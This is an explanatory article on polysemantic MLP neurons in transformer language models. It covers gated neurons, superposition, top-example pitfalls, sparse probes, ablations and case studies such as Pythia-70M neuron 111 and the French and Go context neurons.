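# Polysemantic MLP neurons in transformer language models

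## What an MLP neuron does and what makes one polysemantic

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in a neural network that responds strongly to several kinds of input that have nothing obvious in common. In language models, these neurons are in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one such neuron, from a small model, which fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The idea became famous through a 2020 example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

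If every neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could label the neurons and use the labels to work out what the model computes. But many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they stood for several things at once, so much of the field moved to studying units that a second, smaller network learns from the model. By late 2026 several groups had returned to neurons, arguing that many are less polysemantic than they had seemed. Whether a given neuron counts as polysemantic depends a good deal on what one measures, and understanding the measurements requires knowing the arithmetic that a neuron performs.

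### From tokens to neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it. Attention modules carry information from one token to another, and MLP layers then work on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one round of this as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

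h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the model turns the logits into probabilities.

The MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters. With x for the vector that enters, the layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b)

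W_in has one row for each neuron and W_out has one column for each neuron. The function σ acts on each number separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone; GELU and SiLU are smoothed relatives of it. Multiplying the formula out shows that the layer is a sum over neurons:

a_i = σ(w_in,i · x + b_i)

MLP(x) = a_1 w_out,1 + a_2 w_out,2 + …

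Neuron i fires when the dot product of the row w_in,i with x is large enough, and the dot product is large when x points along that row. The bias b_i sets the threshold and is usually negative in a neuron that fires rarely. The resulting number a_i is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron adds its output vector, the column w_out,i, to the residual stream, scaled by a_i. This vector is fixed after training, so a neuron that fires on both citations and Korean adds a multiple of the same vector in both cases.

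*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron as detecting one concept and writing another. It uses this description to aid intuition without assuming it is true, which seems the right way to treat it.

### Gated neurons

Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use a gated MLP layer, in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream. If g is the neuron's gate vector and u its second input vector (the "up" vector), the activation is

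a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

For large positive z, SiLU(z) is almost z. For negative z it stays slightly below zero and never falls under about −0.28. The gate reading therefore controls how much of the up reading gets through. With readings of size 3 and 2, the four sign combinations come out like this:

| Gate reading g·x | Up reading u·x | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
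|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +2 | +5.72 | adds the output vector strongly |
| +3 | −2 | −5.72 | subtracts it strongly |
| −3 | +2 | −0.28 | subtracts it slightly |
| −3 | −2 | +0.28 | adds it slightly |

So a gated neuron has two strong ways of firing where a ReLU neuron has one. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated neuron as two units for this reason, one per sign. When the gate reading is large and positive, the activation is close to the plain product (g·x)(u·x), and that product equals

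¼ [((u + g)·x)² − ((u − g)·x)²]

Strong positive activations occur on inputs that project heavily onto u + g, and strong negative ones on inputs that project heavily onto u − g. These two directions are roughly orthogonal, and the formula doesn't require their meanings to be related. Pooling both signs can therefore make a neuron look polysemantic even when each sign has a single meaning.

The weak combinations can also matter. In *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector aligns with the token "again". Its largest positive activations, up to 3.48, showed no pattern. Its most common state was a positive gate and negative up value, at 67.7% of activations, and the strongest of these mostly came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". The text was clearly connected with "again" only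 when both values were negative, for instance on "once" in "once again". This happened 17.34% of the time, with activations of at most 1.58, so a list of the neuron's highest activations would have missed it.

### Why single neurons are candidates for meaningful units

If σ were the identity function, one could apply any rotation to the neuron activations, undo it in W_out, and get a layer that computes the same function with different neurons. There would be no reason to treat one set of neurons as more meaningful than another. ReLU removes this freedom because it applies to each activation separately and sets negative values to zero, so rotating before ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating after it.

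A space has a privileged basis when the architecture singles out its axes like this. The activations inside an MLP layer have a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not, because nothing in it acts on coordinates one by one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, saw this difference in Llama 3.1 8B when they looked for the units behind its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used neuron activations than when they used coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where W_out has already mixed the neurons together.

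A privileged basis makes individual neurons more likely to have a clear meaning, but training can still produce a neuron that represents two different features.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, the residual stream has three coordinates, which measure how strongly the current token is associated with chess notation, recipes and weather reports. Neuron A uses ReLU and has the input row (2, 2, 0) and bias b = −1. On a chess token, x = (1, 0, 0), its activation is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. On a recipe token, x = (0, 1, 0), it is also 1. On a weather token, it is ReLU(−1) = 0.

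If A's output vector raises the logits of "Nf3" and "tablespoon" by one point each, the neuron raises "tablespoon" even in the middle of a chess game, and some other part of the model has to lower it. Later layers cannot recover from A's activation alone whether the text was about chess or cooking.

Now add neuron B, with input row (2, 0, 2) and the same b:

| Input | Activation of A | Activation of B |
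|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe | 1 | 0 |
| Weather | 0 | 1 |
| Recipe and weather together | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, but the pair can distinguish all three because, of the three, only chess activates both neurons. As the bottom row shows, a text that is both a recipe and a weather report produces exactly the same activations as chess. This ambiguity does the model little harm as long as such texts are rare.

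### Polysemanticity, superposition and their lookalikes

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature, meaning one property of the input that most people would recognise, and a polysemantic neuron as one that activates for several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a polysemantic neuron must have large activations on two distinct concepts, and intervening on those activations must change the model's behaviour with respect to both. A neuron that fires on recipes and on an unrelated concept, but has no effect on how the model handles recipes, is therefore polysemantic only under the 2023 definition. This difference in definitions explains much of the disagreement between the 2023 and 2026 work.

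Both definitions depend on the word "unrelated", which there is no neutral way to apply. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that inputs that look unrelated may share a regularity that is apparent only once the computation is understood. They still hold that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

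Neurons are most often mistaken for polysemantic when they respond to a broad category. Suppose a researcher tests a neuron for football and finds that only 300 of the 1,000 tokens it fires on concern football. It is a sports neuron if the other 700 are about tennis and cricket, but polysemantic if they are HTTP headers. Precision is 30% either way, so the researcher has to look at the other 700 tokens to tell which it is. Gurnee and colleagues similarly caution that, with their own method, low precision and high recall (the neuron fires on nearly all the football tokens but also on many others) may mean either a polysemantic neuron or one that responds to a more general concept than the one tested.

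Superposition is the hypothesis that a whole layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, as A and B do in miniature. It depends on sparsity, meaning that few of the concepts occur in any one place. If a layer uses superposition, some of its neurons must be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a counterexample.

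Their toy model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron. The neuron records only which pair the input belongs to, so the model never represents the four kinds separately and there is no superposition.

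Barez and colleagues therefore class superposition in large language models as an unestablished hypothesis. They also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that mixed neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some researchers now doubt that the hypothesis holds for MLP neurons at all. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition only in the residual stream, and Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire attributes the mixed neurons of early models to other causes. None of this contradicts the observation that particular neurons fire on unrelated things.

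A concept can be spread over many neurons without any of them being polysemantic. For example, ten neurons might each respond to chess and to nothing else. In the worked example, chess is spread over two neurons, and each of them also responds to something else. Finding that a fact or a phrase involves dozens of neurons is therefore not enough to show that any of them is polysemantic.

### What each kind of evidence can show

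Most accounts of a neuron start from its top examples, the passages where its activation is highest. To find them, a researcher runs the model over a corpus and records the activation on every token. Gerstner and Schütze used about 20 million tokens and kept 16 passages for each sign combination. This method takes little compute and shows directly what activates the neuron most strongly. However, it leaves out all weaker activations, and its results depend on what the corpus happens to contain. A reader can also see a theme in the passages that doesn't reflect what the neuron responds to, as happened with one Pythia neuron. Someone who looks only at the preceding text can also judge passages on different subjects to be unrelated when the same word is likely to come next in all of them.

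Sampling passages from the whole activation range corrects for the first of these faults. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared this method with using only top activations in Gemma 3 4B, testing how well one can tell a unit's activating passages from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as learned features on top activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range. The same neurons can therefore look monosemantic or polysemantic depending on how the passages are chosen.

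That mixture is harder to interpret. A weak activation adds only a little of the neuron's output vector and may barely affect the model's output. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata also finds that weaker activations tend to involve related topics more than arbitrary ones. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A count of a neuron's roles therefore means little unless the activation threshold is also given.

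A neuron's logit weights measure how much a unit of its activation directly raises or lowers each vocabulary token's score. Computing them requires no corpus, only multiplying the neuron's output vector by the matrix that produces the logits. If the tokens with the highest weights form a coherent group, that suggests the neuron has a single output function, even if its inputs vary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) bases its case for neurons on what each one contributes as well as what activates it. But logit weights cover only the direct path to the output. A neuron in an early layer may act mainly by activating later neurons, and its logit weights can then look like noise. For gated neurons, the sign of the activation also matters, because a negative activation reverses the effect on every token. Gerstner and Schütze expected from the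 weights that their "again" neuron would mostly have positive activations, but it mostly had negative ones.

None of these three methods establishes that the model's behaviour depends on the neuron. To test that, researchers ablate the neuron by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over a corpus, and measure the change in the model's predictions. If a neuron's activation is near 0.6 on almost all text, setting it to zero gives the later layers inputs that did not occur in training, and part of the damage to the predictions comes from those unusual inputs. Arora and colleagues use the average for their main results and note this weakness of using zero.

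To show a mixed role in the stricter sense, researchers have to ablate the neuron separately on each kind of input. If a neuron fires on chess 99 times for every time it fires on a recipe, its overall effect will be nearly all chess, whatever it does for recipes. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss of a neuron that normally contributes to the output.

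### Comparison with dictionary features

The remaining method asks whether a different set of units describes the layer better. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Write a for the vector of all the neuron activations on one token. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e (a − b_d) + b_e)

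and a decoder rebuilds the original vector:

â = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small, on average over many tokens:

‖a − â‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the other penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of f is the activation of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction in the space of neuron activations. These columns have length one because otherwise the network could shrink the activity penalty by making f small and the columns long.

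The chess example shows why the penalty separates concepts. On a chess token, a = (1, 1). A dictionary with only the two neuron directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), has to activate both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary adds a third direction halfway between them, it needs only one feature at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to give chess its own feature. That feature would also activate on the recipe that doubles as a weather report, since the neuron activations are identical.

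A dictionary of features can be used to split a neuron's activation into parts. The decoder equation gives neuron i's activation as a constant plus a sum over features, where each term is a feature's activation times its weight on that neuron. If the neuron's firing on citations comes from one feature and its firing on Korean from another, and each feature is coherent by itself, that is good evidence that the layer as a whole separates citations from Korean even though the neuron does not.

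The autoencoder's features are weaker evidence about what the model uses, because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, without reference to the model's predictions. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary learning can produce interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and that many of the features may have no causal role. Arora and colleagues add that the reconstruction always has some error and that dictionary features can themselves be polysemantic. The number of separate concepts found in a neuron also depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, and features tend to split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

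## A Pythia-70M neuron that fires on unrelated word sequences

In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues listed more than 100 properties that a text can have, such as being in French or ending in the phrase "prime factors", and looked for the neurons that best detect each one. A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite order, finding features first and leaving a researcher to work out what each one stands for. The study covered seven sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. The smallest, Pythia-70M, has 70 million parameters and six MLP layers of 2,048 neurons each. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of this model looked like a detector for one phrase, but it also fires on many unrelated ones.

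### Probing for compound words

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. If a is the vector of all the neuron activations in a layer, a linear probe computes

score = w · a + c

and answers yes when the score is positive. In a k-sparse probe, at most k of the weights in w may differ from zero, so the answer depends on only k neurons. With k = 1, the probe is just a threshold on a single neuron, and training has to find the best neuron and the best threshold.

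The search takes much more computation for larger k, since a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared several shortcuts. The simplest ranks neurons by how much higher their average activation is on texts with the property than on texts without it. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Averaged over models and properties, the simple ranking reached 0.832 with one neuron, about the same as a much slower method for finding the provably best set, while a randomly chosen neuron reached 0.573. A middling score is therefore weak evidence, since almost any neuron carries some information about almost any property.

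The experiment on compound words came from a 2022 proposal by Elhage and colleagues that early MLP neurons join tokens into more useful units. Tokens don't always match units of meaning. For example, "social security" is two tokens, and "Harvard" without a space before it is split into "Har" and "vard". In Pythia, a layer's attention module and MLP both take their input from the residual stream at the start of the layer. The layer 0 MLP therefore receives information about only the current token, and layer 1 is the first place where a neuron could detect a two-token sequence.

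Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, including "prime factors", "social security", "living room" and "blood pressure". They left out pairs in which one word makes the other too easy to guess. For each phrase they collected 24-token passages, of which 2,000 ended in the phrase, 4,000 in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 in a different word followed by its second word. The probe used the activations on the last token.

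Every phrase had many single neurons that separated it from these near misses almost perfectly, but the test included no other text. Suppose a neuron fires on every occurrence of "prime factors", never on "prime minister" or "risk factors", and on one in 10,000 of all other tokens. It would get a perfect score on the test. But in 300 million tokens of ordinary text, it would also fire about 30,000 times on something else. If "prime factors" occurred 300 times in that text, the phrase would account for about 1% of the neuron's activity. These figures are invented, but the real neurons failed in the same way.

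### What the top examples left out

When Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 300 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, the apparent phrase detectors fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Their main example, neuron 111, fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and on a fragment beginning "International Coven", among many others. They found similar mixtures in neuron 0 of layer 1 in all seven models. Neuron 0 is simply the first in the layer, so neuron 111 is unlikely to be a rare exception found by searching through thousands of neurons.

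They also looked at neuron 111's activations over 10 billion tokens of the Pile's training portion. This time, 16 of the top 20 examples were the token "he" inside German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Anyone who saw only that list would probably have labelled the neuron a detector of a German word fragment, with no reason to suspect that it also fires on a phrase from arithmetic.

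Corpus size affects which top examples a researcher sees, because the examples are ranked by activation regardless of how rare they are. A string that occurs 16 times in 10 billion tokens would be expected to occur about 0.5 times in 300 million, so a researcher using the smaller corpus may never see the neuron's strongest trigger. In the larger corpus, that trigger can fill the whole list. Adding text therefore gives a more accurate maximum activation but doesn't make the list more representative.

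Researchers already knew that top examples could mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the explanation of a unit in BERT, an older Google model, could change completely with the dataset. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date. In novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and bags.

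The units that Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT-base produces in its final layer for a special marker at the start of each input, not MLP neurons. This vector is BERT's counterpart to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to have single meanings. Random directions in the same space looked just as meaningful. Two annotators both found a common pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of lists of randomly drawn sentences. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate.

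Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier that identified a sentence's dataset from its vector with high accuracy. Within each region, neighbouring sentences tend to be similar, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to share a theme, even if that theme is specific to their neighbourhood and the direction as a whole doesn't represent it.

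The study is therefore poor evidence about how many MLP neurons are polysemantic, but its warning about method applies to them too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) adds that an explanation based only on highly activating inputs would be unreliable whatever the dataset. A neuron in the much larger Pythia-12B illustrates this. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used a program that repeatedly changes tokens in a 12-token prompt to find versions that activate a chosen neuron strongly and still read as fairly normal text. They ran it 60 times on neuron 5 of layer 10. Activations above 5 almost always came from expressions to do with examples, including "for example", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Below 5, many other kinds of prompt also activated the neuron. A list of its strongest inputs would look consistent, but would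 describe the neuron fairly only at high activations.

### Adding three neurons together

As with the neuron for chess and recipes in the earlier example, neuron 111's activation alone does not reveal which of its triggers occurred. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the model resolves this ambiguity through superposition, and illustrated it with three neurons from one layer that all fire on "social security". Each mostly stays inactive on phrases that contain only one of the two words. Each also has unrelated triggers, some of which activate it more strongly than "social security" does. But the sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else in their data.

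Some invented numbers show how this can work:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| "social media" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "national security" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unrelated phrase P | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Unrelated phrase Q | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Unrelated phrase R | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

No threshold on a single neuron isolates "social security", because each neuron responds more strongly to an unrelated trigger, but a threshold of 8 on the sum of the three neurons' activations does. This works only if the unrelated triggers are different for each neuron, since a phrase that activated all three at strength 3 would be indistinguishable from "social security".

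Gurnee and colleagues plotted similar results for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B, and believed they had found the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Three neurons might also detect something better than one for reasons other than superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for living people, women and footballers, and a probe would then need all three even though none was polysemantic. The individual neurons for "social security" fire on unrelated things, which counts against that explanation.

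The layer might also have a direction for each phrase that does not line up with any one neuron. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations in early layers of Pythia-1B by random matrices, so that each new coordinate was a random blend of all the neurons. The best 50 neurons detected the compound words better than the best 50 random blends. The MLP neurons therefore seem to be meaningful units here, even though they are polysemantic. BERT's coordinates did no better than random directions in the same comparison.

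The argument for superposition also requires that the layer represent more features than it has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did not count the features. They consider this premise evidently true because text contains so many recurring phrases, and they add that GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than its roughly five million neurons. That is plausible for a large model as a whole, but it is an inference about the model's knowledge, not a measurement of any layer. The sum also shows only that the information is available. The researchers computed it themselves and did not test whether later layers of the model do anything equivalent.

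In 2026 Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the search on a larger scale, with 1,500 two-word phrases and more recent models. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, small networks that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using only a few active units at a time. The best single neurons again did very well on the probe, correctly ranking a passage with the phrase against one without it 98.8% of the time on average. But the passage that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and close to 0% of the neurons.

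So the gap between probe scores and behaviour on ordinary text was not specific to Pythia. The check is limited, however, because it considers only the passage that activates a neuron most strongly. Neuron 111 fires on "prime factors" but would fail the check because it fires more strongly on "Schönhe". The near-zero figure shows that these neurons are not dedicated to the phrases, but it does not show how strongly they respond to them.

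One result fits the idea that mixing comes from a shortage of neurons. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in the ordinary Gemma 3 4B. For 20.1% of its neurons, the strongest passage contained the right phrase.

### Why word sequences can share neurons

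Two features that share neurons can be confused in two ways. If only one is present, the model has to tell which it is. If both are present, the model has to recognise that there are two. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the second problem is much harder for neurons to solve, because a medium activation (one feature) then has to mean the same thing for that feature as a high one (both features), while a low activation has to mean something else.

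Rare features seldom cause this harder problem. If two independent features each occur on one token in 1,000, exactly one of them is present on about 2,000 tokens in a million, and both are present on about one. Sequences of a fixed length never cause it, because only one can end at a given token. For example, "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same token, although the recipe and weather report in the earlier example could coincide. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences to represent, far more than the number of neurons in any layer.

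Phrases are also easy to detect with a clear margin. An attention head can copy "social" from the previous position, and the current token supplies "security". If x and y are 1 when their words are present and 0 otherwise, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 for the full phrase and 0 for either word alone. A property like being in French is harder to detect this clearly because the model has to build it up from many small clues. The result behaves more like a probability than a yes or no, so a small genuine value is hard to distinguish from interference by another feature.

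A model may also be able to work with a mixed neuron without spreading its features over other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires for some property of Python code and some property of romance novels. If the residual stream already contains information about whether the text is code or a novel, later layers can combine it with the neuron's activation to recover the right property. The same could hold for neuron 111, since the current token is "factors" in one case and "he" in the other, and the residual stream probably still contains information about that token.

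### A possible signature in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues also asked what the weights of a layer should look like if it makes heavy use of superposition. They worked out an idealised case in which n features, only one of which is ever present, are squeezed into a space of two dimensions. The features sit at equal angles around a circle of radius r, and n ReLU neurons read them back out, each with an input vector that points at its own feature. When feature i is present, neuron j has the activation

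ReLU(r² cos θ + b)

where θ is the angle between the two features. The neuron should output 1 for its own feature and 0 for all others, including the nearest neighbour at an angle of 2π/n. That requires

r² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −r² cos(2π/n)

As the circle fills up, the neighbours get closer, and the neurons need longer input vectors and more negative biases to tell them apart:

| Features on the circle | Length of input vector, r | Bias, b |
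|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 |
| 20 | 4.52 | −19.43 |

They then multiplied the length of the input vector by the bias for every neuron in every Pythia model. Large negative products were concentrated in the early layers. They concluded from this and the argument about phrases that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

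This is the weakest part of Gurnee and colleagues' case, and they acknowledge that something else might explain the weights. The construction has as many neurons as features. It compresses the neurons' input, the residual stream, and they have to assume that superposition there goes along with superposition among the neurons. Large input vectors and negative biases are therefore just as compatible with Linsefors's view that superposition occurs only in the residual stream.

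Shabalin and Piotrowski found independent evidence that early and later layers differ. In Gemma 3 4B, features that closely match a single neuron account for almost none of a transcoder's activity in early layers but more than half by the middle of the model. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful as features, but they also found that the early-layer figures depend on how the transcoder was trained. Early layers also contain simpler neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons in the OPT models that detect one to five particular tokens, whatever comes before them. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of these neurons, and in the larger models many are in the first layer.

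### The French and Go neurons

For contrast, Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons with a single role. They expected to find them for properties of a whole passage, such as its language, because these matter for predicting nearly every token and are hard to store in superposition. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later highlighted this contrast between phrases and languages in a review of the paper. He thought the results had largely held up, but described himself as extremely biased.

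To find neurons specific to one kind of text, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes to predict the passage's language, programming language or source. They then recorded activations on individual tokens to make sure that a supposed French neuron did not respond only to, say, French nouns. One neuron in Pythia-70M fires almost exclusively on French text. In Pythia-1B, neuron 3108 of layer 6 fires almost exclusively on code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but this neuron fires on it only in Go code.

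The evidence so far is only correlational, as it is for neuron 111 and, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes, for top examples in general. But Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the context neurons. They fixed a neuron's activation at zero on every token and measured the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) on different kinds of text. Ablating the French neuron in Pythia-70M raised the model's loss on French passages by 8% on average and hardly changed its loss on other text. That is a large effect for one of the model's 12,288 neurons.

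In Pythia-6.9B, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to model size. However, they may not be comparing French neurons in both models, because their text does not name the context for the larger model, and the neurons they display from it identify sources such as patent documents. Later studies of large models often ablate whole groups of neurons. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports doing this in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. As a control, it also reports ablating randomly chosen neurons, which had a negligible effect.

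The 8% result shows that Pythia-70M relies on this neuron much more to predict French than to predict the other kinds of text in the test. It does not prove that the neuron is monosemantic. The neuron also fires on French names in English text, which could count as part of the same role or as a second one. If it had another, very rare trigger, neither the activation statistics nor an average loss would reveal it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that proving a neuron monosemantic is extremely difficult.

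Neuron 111 is polysemantic by their own definition, but they report no ablation of it. Only separate ablations on "prime factors" and on "Schönhe" could show whether it also meets the stricter definition of Barez and colleagues.

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study of a German neuron in Pythia-70M, examined snapshots from throughout the model's training. It found 229 neurons that at some point distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. Ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss, so one shouldn't assume that a neuron matters to the model just because it detects German. The exception was neuron 669 in layer 3. Fixing it at its average activation on English text raised the finished model's loss on German by more than 10%.

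Even this neuron detected German accurately long before it had much effect on the model's output. It reached an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th snapshot, yet ablating it at the 20th raised the loss by only 0.4%. Quirke and colleagues found that its later effect came through two routes. The neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens, and it also activates neurons in later layers that complete German three-token sequences. Those later neurons had learned the sequences first and gradually came to depend on the German neuron. An accurate detector can thus have almost no effect on the output, and the same may be true of neuron 111's responses to some of its many triggers.

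A null result for neuron 111 would also be hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that track facts about people, such as gender or occupation, one at a time. This had very little effect on the model's answers, and they could not tell whether other neurons were compensating or the model had already computed the fact elsewhere.

Firmer causal evidence that early MLP layers join tokens together comes from experiments on entire layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took English words that are normally one token and split them in two, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They then measured how closely the model's late-layer vector for the split word matched its vector for the intact one. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.95 for splits that the model handled well. Setting the output of the layer-1 MLP to zero on the second piece reduced this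 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP layer, while doing the same beyond layer 3 made almost no difference. By moving activations from one word to another, they found that attention in layer 1 passes on a weak signal about the first piece and that the MLP combines it with the second. They found the same division of labour in twelve models. Their interventions change the output of thousands of neurons at once, so they don't show whether any single neuron joins tokens for several unrelated phrases.

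## Pythia-6.9B neurons for grammar and document structure

Few people would dispute that neuron 111 of Pythia-70M is polysemantic, because it fires on phrases with nothing obvious in common. Other neurons fire on inputs that seem related but don't match any standard grammatical category. Gurnee and colleagues found two of these in Pythia-6.9B by training the same kind of sparse probe on text with a grammatical label for every word.

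### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a neuron's firings that fall on the category being tested. Recall is the share of the category's tokens on which the neuron fires. If TP is the number of tokens in the category on which it fires, FP the number outside the category on which it fires, and FN the number in the category that it misses, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN)

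In an invented example, a text has 150 verbs, 20 of them passive. Neuron P fires on all 20 passive verbs, 5 other verbs and 15 prepositions. Neuron V fires on 90 of the 150 verbs and on 10 words that are not verbs.

| Neuron | Category | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Passive verbs | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| V | Verbs | 90 | 10 | 60 | 90% | 60% | 0.72 |

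The F1 scores are similar, but P fires on too much and V on too little.

Neuron 8915 in layer 8 of Pythia-6.9B resembles P. It fires on all passive verbs, but also on adjacent adpositions (in English, mostly prepositions such as "by") and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun, like "written" in "a letter written by Mary". Neuron 7566 in layer 9 resembles V. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives. The exceptions are passive verbs, verb forms used as adjectives, the plural main verbs of sentences and some past participles.

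Low precision doesn't make neuron 8915 polysemantic. Many linguists would also call "written" passive in "a letter written by Mary", so if it is counted as an error, the fault may lie more in the labels than in the neuron. The preposition next to a passive verb is often the "by" that introduces whoever did the action. Perhaps the neuron detects passive constructions, while the labels mark only some of the verbs in them. This would fit the examples, but it is a guess based only on activations.

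### How negative examples can hide a neuron's other triggers

A probe's precision depends on which negative examples the researcher includes. For properties that only verbs can have, such as tense, Gurnee and colleagues used other verbs as negative examples. Under that rule, neuron P would not be tested on prepositions. Its false positives would fall from 20 to 5, raising its precision to 80% and its F1 to 0.89 without any change to the neuron.

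No single choice of negatives avoids the problem. Suppose a researcher looks for a politician neuron by comparing politicians' names with random tokens. A neuron for people in general would also pass, because few random tokens concern people. If the negatives were only other people's names, a neuron for anything political would pass.

In a probe on the LaTeX source of scientific papers, one Pythia-6.9B neuron detected paper-title tokens with an F1 above 0.95. But Gurnee and colleagues found that, by raw count, less than half of its activations were on paper titles and the rest were on section titles.

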